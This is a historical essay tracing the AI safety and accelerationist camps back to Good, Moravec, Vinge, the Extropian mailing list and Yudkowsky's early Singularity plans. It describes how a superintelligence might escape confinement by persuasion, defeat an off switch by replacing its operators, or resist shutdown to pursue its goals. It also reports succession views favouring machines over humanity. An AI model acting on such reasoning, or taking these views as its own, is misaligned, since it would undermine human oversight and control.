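# The ideological origins of the divide between AI safety and accelerationism

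## The two camps and what counts as a shared origin

The AI safety camp and the accelerationist camp are loose groups of researchers, investors, company founders and writers who disagree about how fast to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Members of the safety camp believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that its makers should work under constraints until they know how to make it safe. Accelerationists believe that companies should develop AI as fast as they can, and that restraint is the greater danger. The disagreement became public after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, but it began much earlier, and some of the people who started it were once on the same side.

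In September 2026 the news agency AFP listed prominent figures in the dispute, in an article eNCA published as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). The worried side of the list includes Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic; the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; the physicist Max Tegmark, who organised a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The accelerationists are mostly investors and executives, among them the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips used for AI. AFP places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a cautious middle group, whose executives talk about safety while continuing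 to develop AI.

AFP sorts people largely by what they say in public, which is an imperfect guide to what they do. Amodei's company is itself at the frontier of the technology. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that it aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its planned November stock listing. Critics call that hypocrisy. Amodei's defenders in the safety camp answer that only a company at the frontier can set standards for the rest.

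### The shared vocabulary

Both camps use the same terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of mental work that humans can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of it. The idea of an intelligence explosion links the two. The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, described it in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is mental work, a machine that outdid every human at mental work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Many early writers called the result the Singularity.

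An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or humanity intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the research group most closely associated with Yudkowsky. MIRI's *The Problem* divides alignment into choosing the right goal for a system and getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI's researchers think the second is the more basic difficulty, because they see no reliable way to do it.

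Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Many of the first people to take AGI seriously were transhumanists who looked forward to it.

### Four questions

The camps differ less over how powerful AI will become than their tone suggests. MIRI's researchers think AI's abilities are not limited to the human level. They point out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, starting with no knowledge of the game, could beat any human player within three days. Andreessen expects intelligence and energy to reinforce each other and create ever more abundance. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares MIRI's text with Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and finds that MIRI fears self-improving AI while Andreessen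 celebrates it. But the camps agree more about the size of the change than about its nature. Andreessen describes AI as a multiplier of human intelligence, while MIRI's researchers describe a separate agent with its own goals.

That difference drives the disagreement over whether AI will be safe by default. MIRI argues, roughly, that a system able to finish long and difficult projects must keep pursuing a result when it meets obstacles. It also argues that engineers cannot be confident modern AI will end up with the goals they wanted, because they train it rather than write its goals by hand. In MIRI's view, a system can achieve almost any goal better if it stays switched on and controls more resources, and this brings it into conflict with people. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Their estimate is at the high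 end for their camp. Hinton has said that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments, and on another occasion that the risk is above 50%.

Accelerationists tend to answer that waiting does harm. Fortune (2023) highlighted the manifesto's claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths. People in the safety camp can accept this, and most of them also want the medicines AI could help develop. But the harm from delay outweighs the danger only if the danger is small or delay does little to reduce it, and the manifesto's readers have to decide whether either is true before they can accept its argument.

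The camps disagree most about whether competition or central control is the greater danger. MIRI's researchers see companies racing towards a point of no return, and want governments to agree on an "off switch" that could halt development everywhere. Andreessen sees that kind of control as the threat. He regards markets as the best way available to find out what works, and warns that regulation would create a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from startups and open-source rivals. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement begun in 2022, treats faster technological growth as a moral aim. Beff, one of its founders, goes further than Andreessen, arguing in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that no central authority can see enough of a complex society to steer it, and that rules suppress the variety a society needs to adapt. Accelerationists are not alone in fearing concentrated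 power. According to AFP, OpenAI's first backers founded it partly because they did not trust Google to control the technology.

Accelerationists disagree among themselves about whether humans must stay in charge. The safety camp generally wants people to keep control, and MIRI's staff regard losing it as the catastrophe. Andreessen presents AI as strengthening human agency, so in that view the question hardly arises. Beff writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and ...", and expects intelligence to move into machines to reach the stars. This is a version of succession, the idea that machines may rightly replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. An investor can oppose AI regulation without believing any of this, so not everyone on AFP's list necessarily shares Beff's position.

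### Outside the two camps

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study based on interviews and computational text analysis, describes three ongoing disputes over what AI means. Only one includes the argument over whether to speed up or slow down. The other two are about how people should develop AI and whether an AI system is a tool or an agent.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the question of whether AGI will transform society at all comes before the question of whether it will help or harm society. They call those who largely take the transformation for granted "transformationalists", a group that includes both those who predict doom and the enthusiasts. The preface to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a sceptic's essay, similarly attributes belief in a sudden take-off to AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety advocates.

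The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect large changes. They reject the habit, common to utopians and dystopians, of treating AI as something like a separate species. They base their argument on a distinction between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. Each step can go only so fast, and they think the last ones take decades. Meanwhile, they expect people to keep control by fairly ordinary means, and they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could do more harm than good. In *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, the journalist Ezra Klein described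 the choice to Narayanan as one between seeing AI as a kind of "alien mind" for which history offers no guide and seeing it as close enough to earlier technologies that we have a road map.

Sceptics of runaway progress can cite a 2020 finding, discussed by Fisher and Severini, that research productivity halves about every 13 years. That figure describes research by people, and AI now does some of the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had gained as much on benchmarks in a year as they would previously have gained in two. It attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Narayanan had already written in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the theory holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one that self-improving AI might bring. METR's estimate does not establish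 a discontinuity, but it makes one much less hypothetical than it looked in 2025. Narayanan also claims that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim depends on the speed of adoption, so it could hold even if research gets faster.

Critics who focus on present harms object to the premise because they think talk of a coming superintelligence, hopeful or fearful, draws attention away from surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers by systems already in use. Fortune (2023) had identified "at least three extremes" by June of that year, with Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, representing the third, alongside Andreessen and those trying to prevent doomsday. Oldenburg and Papyshev use the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) as their example of this group. Its researchers want communities to help decide what gets built, and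 they consider refusing to build a harmful system a legitimate choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text for each group, so their comparison reflects the manifestos better than the views of each group's members.

These critics do not fit neatly between the two camps. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), DAIR's founder, Timnit Gebru, calls claims of existential risk overblown and says the real story is "regulatory capture". Andreessen makes a similar-sounding charge, but he accuses the companies of wanting new law to keep competitors out, while Gebru accuses them of wanting to police themselves and escape liability under existing law.

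### Descent, reaction and resemblance

Those two accusations show how easily two people can start from different ideas and end up using similar words, so a history of ideas needs some test of what counts as a connection. It helps to distinguish three kinds of link.

In this report, one group descends from another if documents show that they shared people, institutions or money, or that a writer in one cited a writer in the other. The Extropians, a transhumanist group, ran a mailing list in the 1990s. According to Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, its participants included Yudkowsky, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so there is a line of descent from transhumanism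 to the safety camp. Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that a major funder of AI safety supports, but the claim about who posted to the list can be checked against records. Participation in the same list proves that the members were in contact, but not that they agreed then or later.

Citations are also uncertain evidence of a shared origin. In a note to the e/acc principles, Beff writes that seeing capitalism as a form of intelligence was "also something that Nick Land would emphasize". Land is the philosopher who described capitalism and technology as a self-driving process that will outgrow humanity. The note shows that Beff knew of Land's work, but he could have taken the idea from Land or noticed the likeness afterwards.

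Reaction means defining oneself against an opponent. A news report quoted in Language Log's *Effective X* explains that the name "effective accelerationism" is a riff on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Whoever coined the name must have known about EA, so there was contact, but copying a rival's name is very weak evidence of sharing the rival's beliefs.

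Resemblance here means similar ideas without proven contact between the people who held them. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Fisher and Severini rightly call Adams a forerunner of the Singularity's prophets, but they don't name anyone who passed the law from him to the computer scientists of the 1980s. The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin is harder to classify. Fisher and Severini report strong echoes of his ideas in the same movement and "a possible direct historical link". If someone documented that link, it would count as descent rather than resemblance.

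### The genetic fallacy

Even a complete account of where the two camps' ideas came from would not show which camp is right. Judging a belief true or false by its origin is the genetic fallacy. Someone may believe it will rain tomorrow because they read it in a horoscope, and the belief may still be true.

People in this dispute are often tempted to explain their opponents' views by mood, money or ideology, and Fisher and Severini collect several examples. Hinton has put the gap between optimists and pessimists down to temperament, and has attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Andreessen divides the worried into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who group seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL, connect enthusiasm for AGI with eugenics. Any of these might accurately explain why someone holds a belief, but a belief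 can be right even if it comes from gloom or a financial interest.

Origins matter when the evidence for a claim is that many people believe it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of experts for its forecast that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini object that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and that in one survey fewer than a third of those invited replied. If the respondents got their expectations from the same few writers, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who formed their views independently. This is a fair criticism of the surveys, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, and AI progress since 2014 supports the forecast better than the surveys did.

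## The Extropians and the wish to hasten superhuman AI, 1965–2000

I. J. Good wanted the intelligence explosion to come soon. He opened his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", and he thought it more likely than not that one would be built by the end of the century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The film-maker James Barrat says in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage tend to leave out both the opening sentence and the condition.

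Good expected engineers to learn how to control such a machine from the machine itself. But a machine that gives honest advice about its own control is already doing most of what its makers want, so his condition assumes away much of the problem.

Good had worried about this before, and he continued to. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk, quotes him writing in 1959 that the explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. By 1970 Good had seen that an off switch might not help, because a machine could recommend who should operate it and that they be paid well, then replace them with robots. He asked for an association to study the safeguards. In 1998, aged 82, he wrote in a biographical note for an award ceremony that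 he suspected "survival" in his famous first sentence should read "extinction". Nobody read the note aloud, but Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant and reports that Good's reason was that nobody can prevent the machines from taking over, because nations compete.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also expected machines to take over, and he welcomed it. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had usurped it. Culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, leaving DNA "out of a job". In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book, the novelist Brad Leithauser took Moravec to be asking that living things be divided first into an organic empire and an inorganic one. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought the book dangerous.

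Moravec gave an argument for hurrying, which Muehlhauser reproduces. He granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but argued that a culture that stands still will not survive, because sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit or the sun will expand. A bigger and more capable culture can cope with more of these dangers, and the worst ones are rare, so a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of lasting forever. This is mathematically possible, since the probability of surviving every period stays above zero if the risk shrinks quickly enough from one period to the next. But the culture may long outlast its human members, so the argument is a reason to hurry only for someone who already counts the machines as heirs.

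Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, was less cheerful. He told a NASA symposium in March 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the change to be fast for a reason similar to Good's. He argued that animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials even faster would outpace humans as humans had outpaced other animals.

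Vinge quoted Good's condition that the machine be docile, but wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He didn't think confinement would work either, because a person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly would eventually talk their way out. He expected built-in rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to be effective would make the machine less able than unrestricted ones, which competitors would choose instead. He listed human extinction as one possible outcome and added that it might not be the scariest.

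Yet Vinge did not want to stop. He argued that each advance in automation brought such a great advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He thought people could still set the initial conditions, though, as with starting an avalanche, the right push might not be obvious. He had hoped that raising human intelligence with computers would prove safer than building AI from scratch, but by the end of the essay he was unsure, since it might create a sinister elite with instincts formed by "fang and talon".

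Moravec, Vinge and, late in life, Good all thought competition would push people towards superhuman machines. Moravec concluded that people should hurry, Vinge that they should guide the machines' development, and Good compared them to lemmings. Vinge's essay can be read both as a warning and as a reason not to bother with a ban.

### Max More's movement

The Extropians took up these ideas much more optimistically. Max More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined extropy as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement", and Extropians as those who seek to increase it. More was an English philosopher who had settled in California and changed his surname from O'Connor. He had started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with Tom Morrow, the pen name of the legal scholar Tom Bell. By August 1992 he was executive director of the Extropy Institute,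 the title he used to sign an early version of the principles that the Lifeboat Foundation has reprinted. The Observer (1995) described the movement as almost a parody of the American Dream and reported that its members had Extropian names, T-shirts, a handshake and a greeting ("Upward and Outward!").

The version of *The Extropian Principles* sent to the movement's mailing list in July 1996 had five headings, whose initials spelled BEST DO IT SO. Boundless Expansion meant seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, and removing political, cultural and biological limits on what a person could become. Self-Transformation meant continual moral, intellectual and physical improvement. Dynamic Optimism meant positive expectations that lead people to act, and Intelligent Technology meant using science to overcome the limits of biology and culture. Spontaneous Order meant support for "decentralized,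 voluntaristic social coordination processes", a wording preserved in the Christian Transhumanism wiki's *Principles of Extropy*.

More's principles centre on a person who wants to live longer and become cleverer, by whatever means become available. None of the five headings is about building a superhuman AI. Moravec's hope that machines will carry on when people are gone is different, although a reader could easily fit it under Boundless Expansion.

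More did want people to act. When a list member complained in September 1998 that Dynamic Optimism needed constant explaining, More (1998) answered that he had chosen "dynamic" to rule out "a sit-back-and-wait kind of optimism". He was revising the principles at the time, and his draft, *Extropian Principles 3.0* (1998), raised their number from five to seven. In October, More announced that Open Society would replace Spontaneous Order. The older phrase sounds most like Beff and Andreessen on markets and central control, but similar wording alone does not show that their ideas descend from the Extropians.

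### Who was on the list

The mailing list began in 1991, and its members argued about everything from cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to Mars. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable copy of the archive, counts about 130,000 messages by 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Historians cannot read most of the first five years of discussion. Muehlhauser explains that early subscribers agreed to keep their discussions private, and the public archive starts in 1996. It therefore doesn't include what the founders said to each other about AI before Vinge's essay appeared or in the three years after.

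Some names on the lists of famous members that circulate today are better documented than others. The economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographer Hal Finney and Eliezer Yudkowsky all signed messages in a discussion of Vinge in September 1998, and Nick Bostrom wrote a comment for it. Wei Dai, who designed an early scheme for digital money, took part in the list and later hosted a copy of the archive. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* relies on Wikipedia for the membership of Nick Szabo, another pioneer of digital money, and Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology (the idea of building things molecule by molecule), so their inclusion is plausible but less certain.

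### The argument over Vinge, September 1998

Hanson had noticed that discussions of the Singularity kept breaking down because everyone meant something different by it, so he asked list members and several outside writers to debate only Vinge's version. This partly worked. Vinge answered that he was making two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress, and it would bring kinds of progress that people would find harder to understand than earlier ones. Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle", and complained that this only meant that big changes would come with superhumans. But by then the contributors had set out most of the disagreements that later divided the safety camp from its critics.

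Much of the argument was about speed. Hanson accepted that people would probably copy human minds into computers, and that this would bring spurts of growth. He doubted that smarter minds would keep producing smarter minds ever faster, because inventors make the easy improvements first. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, but chips had kept improving at their usual pace because designing them had also become harder. Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Vinge still ranked a very sudden take-off first among the possibilities, followed by no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage such complex software.

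Vinge had also written that the world after the Singularity would be unknowable, and several contributors disliked this even more than his dates. Finney observed that insects understand nothing about people but still avoid them fairly well, so people might be able to predict a few things about superhuman minds. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, thought the idea of a total transformation was dangerous because it encouraged a feeling of helplessness. Bostrom called unpredictability a "mental block", and pointed out that believing in it removes any reason to try to make the Singularity go well.

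Bostrom then described how superintelligence could go well. People would create it, so they could choose its values, and those values would determine what the future looked like. He saw no reason for it to rebel in the name of some worthier goal, because the urge to do so is at most a fact about human psychology. A superintelligence might exist solely to turn the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one. This is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The safety camp now treats that thesis as a reason for alarm, but Bostrom was not especially alarmed. He wrote that unintended values were possible but would require "a serious mistake", and he did not say how easy such a mistake would be to make. The safety camp's alarm depends on how easy it is, so the alarm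 must have come from something other than the thesis itself.

Other contributors worried about who would have the power. Sandberg asked whether a single group might get far ahead of everyone else. He thought it unlikely because rivals and early prototypes would surround any new technology, noting that the United States had been unable to keep the atomic bomb to itself. Alexander Chislenko, who wanted a free market of many cooperating minds, feared a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg" and asked for research on safeguards. Finney could imagine some people pushing forward while others hung back, and he remarked in passing that such tension often ends in catastrophe. The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether a superintelligence would care to dominate anyone, noting that Richard Feynman never ran for president.

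### Yudkowsky and the halving series

No one in this discussion was in more of a hurry than Yudkowsky, then about to turn nineteen. He had been pressing the same case for nearly two years. On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky, in the message *Sites* (1996), had told the list about a new essay called *Staring Into the Singularity*. The essay included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He also promised to explain why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. (Two years later Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, published a series of educated guesses about exactly that.)

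Readers of the essay remembered its opening. The blogger Laurel Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, was still quoting it nine years later. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and suppose the researchers who bring this about are themselves computer programs as capable as humans. They take two years to double the speed of computers. Now they think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of research in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on. The total time is

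2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Each term is half the one before, so the sum never passes four. After *n* doublings, the speed has risen by a factor of 2ⁿ and 4 ÷ 2ⁿ years remain. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, at the end of which computing power would become infinite.

The arithmetic is right. What carries the result is the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of research, two years of a researcher's own thinking time, no matter how many came before. If each doubling is harder than the last, the series changes:

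| Research each doubling needs, compared with the one before | Years the doublings take | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Steady doubling every 2 years |
| 3 times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | Ever slower progress |

The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows more or less than twofold at each step. The series also holds only if nothing but thinking takes time. If engineers needed a month to build each new generation of chips, however fast the designers thought, the doublings would come at least a month apart, and speed would never become infinite. It could still increase about 4,000-fold a year.

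Hanson called the passage the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but he disputed the first assumption on the list. He wrote that world population had tripled since 1930 and many more people were designing computers, yet the doubling time had not shrunk to match. He doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time. Damien Sullivan, a student at Caltech, added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would produce exponential growth, but not why the growth should become explosive.

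Yudkowsky stopped defending the series as a forecast the same day. He replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that nothing justified continuing it forever. But he also called it pessimistic, because it counted only faster thinking and ignored better thinking. Better thinking would help with hard problems, but Hanson's question was whether the problems get harder faster than the thinkers improve, and Yudkowsky had no figures on that. Hanson's figures were limited too, since they described a world in which humans did nearly all the research.

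Yudkowsky's confidence rested mostly on his own abilities. He told the list he thought he could build a mind with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a "Manhattan Project". He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

### Allegiance to the Singularity

In a comment for the same discussion, Yudkowsky warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether superintelligences improve the species that create them or take those species apart for their atoms, but he would side with the superintelligences if it came to a choice.

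Yudkowsky argued that he could not work out the ultimate good himself, but smarter beings would be better at finding it and acting on it, so creating them was the sensible interim goal. Any sound objection would occur to them too, and they would correct their course or shut down. He acknowledged that this argument depends on morality being a matter of truth that enough intelligence will discover and then obey. If morality depended on the observer instead, he conceded, he "could be suicidally wrong".

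Good had wanted a docile machine, but the same belief led Yudkowsky to think that a machine with imposed goals was the dangerous kind. An order to serve humans might go wrong if the machine's idea of "serve" or "humans" drifted. His rule was never to lie to an AI and never to try to control it except by truthful argument. In the autumn of 1998, Bostrom argued in the same exchange that a superintelligence would keep whatever values its makers gave it, while Yudkowsky argued that it would find the right ones for itself. Bostrom's view is now a central premise of the safety camp, and Yudkowsky, that camp's future leader, changed his mind within a few years.

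### Planning for 2005

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned the interim meaning of life into a plan of action. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less capable than a human but can redesign itself and use each improvement to make the next. He set a deadline of 2010 but preferred 2005. He stressed that these dates were targets for a project, not predictions of the most likely course of events.

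Yudkowsky set the deadline because he feared human extinction. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to cause it, through a war fought with weapons that could sterilise the planet, and he wanted a superhuman mind in place first to prevent it. Moravec had argued similarly about viruses and asteroids. Yudkowsky was therefore trying to avert an existential risk before he thought of AI as one, and he already felt that the work was urgent and that everything depended on the few people doing it. He could keep these convictions when he later came to see AI as a danger instead of a remedy, which may help explain how he could change sides so completely.

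Much of the plan would look familiar to today's accelerationists. Yudkowsky wanted volunteers to write the core software in the open, and companies to build an industry on it by selling debugging tools. He expected Silicon Valley millionaires to become the main donors. He told supporters to be ready to oppose any regulation of AI research, to evade it if it passed, and if necessary to move the project to Australia or even China. He preferred that politicians and television producers not notice the project, though he doubted it would stay unnoticed.

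The plan also called for a nonprofit with one or two full-time developers at first and perhaps a couple of dozen staff later. Its founders set it up in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute, intending it to create superhuman AI. The same organisation, now called MIRI, asks governments for an off switch. After the founding, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan that made the project smaller and more private. He now thought a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had supposed, so a private research team would design it, without open-source volunteers and perhaps without an industry.

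### How far the list agreed

Yudkowsky did not think he was speaking for the Extropians. He called people who shared his goal Singularitarians, and they had their own mailing list. In *The Singularitarian Principles* he tried to define the word strictly enough that the definition would hold even for an AI that joined the cause, and found that only four of his principles met that standard. One of the sharpest pieces in the 1998 collection was Sullivan's reply to Yudkowsky's advocacy, in which he called belief in minds that humans could never understand a kind of religious faith. The Extropian movement's founder and its best-known economist both thought the Singularity as Vinge described it was unlikely.

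Hanson, a sceptic, chose the surviving highlights of that discussion, fifteen posts and a set of comments. A different editor might have found more Singularitarians among 2,000 authors. Still, Yudkowsky needed a separate name and a separate list, which suggests that putting superhuman AI ahead of everything else, including humanity, was a minority position among people who mostly wanted longer and better lives for themselves.

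The sceptics and the enthusiasts largely agreed, however, in wanting the technology. Nobody in Hanson's collection asked for AI research to slow down. Chislenko, who worried about safeguards, wrote that developing truly intelligent software might be the obstacle to the greatest advances and that people should start on it at once. More argued at length that a superintelligence would not transform the world overnight, but he also wrote that he looked forward to becoming one.

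## How some transhumanists came to fear what they had wanted, 2000–2005

In December 1998, Bostrom asked the Extropian list to consider a delay. He wrote that if waiting a year would dramatically raise the chance that everyone alive survived the Singularity, the right thing to do would be to wait. He wanted superintelligent beings to exist, but he also wanted the people then living to have the chance to become them.

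Yudkowsky accepted some of this, even though he was in a hurry. He said he didn't care when the Singularity came, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so, because the trade-off between time and probability was "all in favor of probability". (He meant the probability that the Singularity would happen at all, while Bostrom meant the probability that people would survive it.) He wanted to hurry because he thought that the longer humanity waited, the more likely it was to destroy itself. The case for hurrying depended on his claim, made two days later, that delay always did harm, though circumstances could change how much (Yudkowsky, 1998).

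Bostrom and Yudkowsky were also still arguing about whether people should choose a superintelligence's values. Bostrom thought it could tell good from bad but might not care, since some very clever humans are wicked, so he wanted its designers to make it value human survival highly. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He warned that if the designers defined "human" too rigidly, the machine might keep people alive forever and forbid them even to relieve their own boredom. Bostrom (1998) replied that designers could add safeguards, such as letting people democratically overrule the machine's other laws. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to an unstoppable three-billion-ton truck, and Bostrom proposed getting into the driver's seat before it picked up speed.

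By 2004 Yudkowsky had come to accept most of Bostrom's position. The fullest account of how this happened is his own, in blog posts from the autumn of 2008 that *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky, 2017) presents as a case study in irrational belief. In one post, *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he says that he can't stand reading his old writing and isn't sure in what order or in which year events happened. Some of his emails and papers from the time survive, and they don't fully match what he remembered.

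### An argument with a zero in it

Yudkowsky's starting point was his own experience of being clever. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008) he recalls that building his moral code had taken intelligence, so it seemed obvious to him that superintelligence would bring "supermorality". In 1997 he tried to turn this intuition into a proof, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Let *p* be the probability that some things really are right and others wrong. If nothing is, he reasoned, then all outcomes are worth the same, and building a superintelligence gains and loses nothing. The expected gain from building one is therefore

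*p* × (gain if there is a right answer) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The second term disappears, so only the first case matters, however small *p* is. In that case there is an answer, which philosophers have failed to find in 2,500 years, so somebody should build a mind that can find it. By this reasoning, anyone who objected that such a mind might wipe out humanity was saying either that extinction was right or that nothing was, and neither seemed to be a reason not to build it.

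This works only if a mind that discovers what is right must also act on it, as Yudkowsky conceded in 1998. In January 1999, he told the list that a question about what to do was the same kind of question as one about a particle's mass. But a mind can know a particle's mass without wanting anything. He later noticed a second gap, described in *Could Anything Be Right?*, another post from 2008. A superintelligence would need some procedure for discovering morality, and he had never asked where it would get one if its programmers didn't supply it.

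Fear of extinction did not slow Yudkowsky down at first. *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) describes how he grew up seeing people who warned about technology as the villains of history. In 1997 or 1998, he heard other enthusiasts claim that defending against nanotechnology would be easy. He replied that attack had beaten defence since 1945, and realised during the argument that humanity might not survive. He kept to his plan, and the danger from nanotechnology became his new reason to hurry. He still believed, as he wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), that "our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors".

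Yudkowsky's first doubt was about whether the second term of the formula was really zero. In 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he wondered whether some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life had no meaning. He thought of Brian Atkins, whose money had started the Singularity Institute. Atkins would presumably rather stay alive whatever philosophers concluded, and Yudkowsky didn't want to take his money for a project that might disregard that wish. If people still have preferences when nothing is objectively right, the outcomes are not all equal to them, so the term isn't zero.

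Yudkowsky treated this as a small problem. He planned to design a fallback morality for the AI to use in the unlikely event that it found none of its own. To do that, he had to work out for the first time how to write a morality into a machine. He now thinks this work changed his mind more than his reasons for starting it did.

### From fallback to necessity

In January 2001, a member of the Extropian list named John Marlow wrote that he strongly favoured developing nanotechnology, despite its dangers, but opposed building an AI brighter than people. Yudkowsky answered that stopping would not be enough, because the world would have to move backwards and stay there forever. He then set out humanity's chances as a product:

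chance of survival = chance that AI comes before nanotechnology × chance that Friendly AI is possible × chance that its first builders get it right.

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for AI that helps people and doesn't harm them. If each of the three factors were 80%, humanity would have about a 51% chance. Yudkowsky said bluntly that if the second were zero, the other two would not matter.

This does not fit the memoir very well. *My Naturalistic Awakening* says that in 2001 Yudkowsky regarded Friendly AI as something to do "just to be sure", and that he only saw the danger clearly the following year. In the email, survival already depends on it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design study almost as long as a book, is just as clear that failure could deprive humanity of its future. A reader of the memoir, who remembered feeling intense relief when the study first appeared,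 commented that most of the change had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said, and the documents support this.

In 2001 Yudkowsky held most of the safety camp's beliefs about the danger of AI, but he still agreed with accelerationists on most of what to do about it. He told Marlow that he thought he knew how to build a Friendly AI, and that AI was much less risky than nanotechnology. On its contents page, *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology) with minus signs, and "selective support" with a plus.

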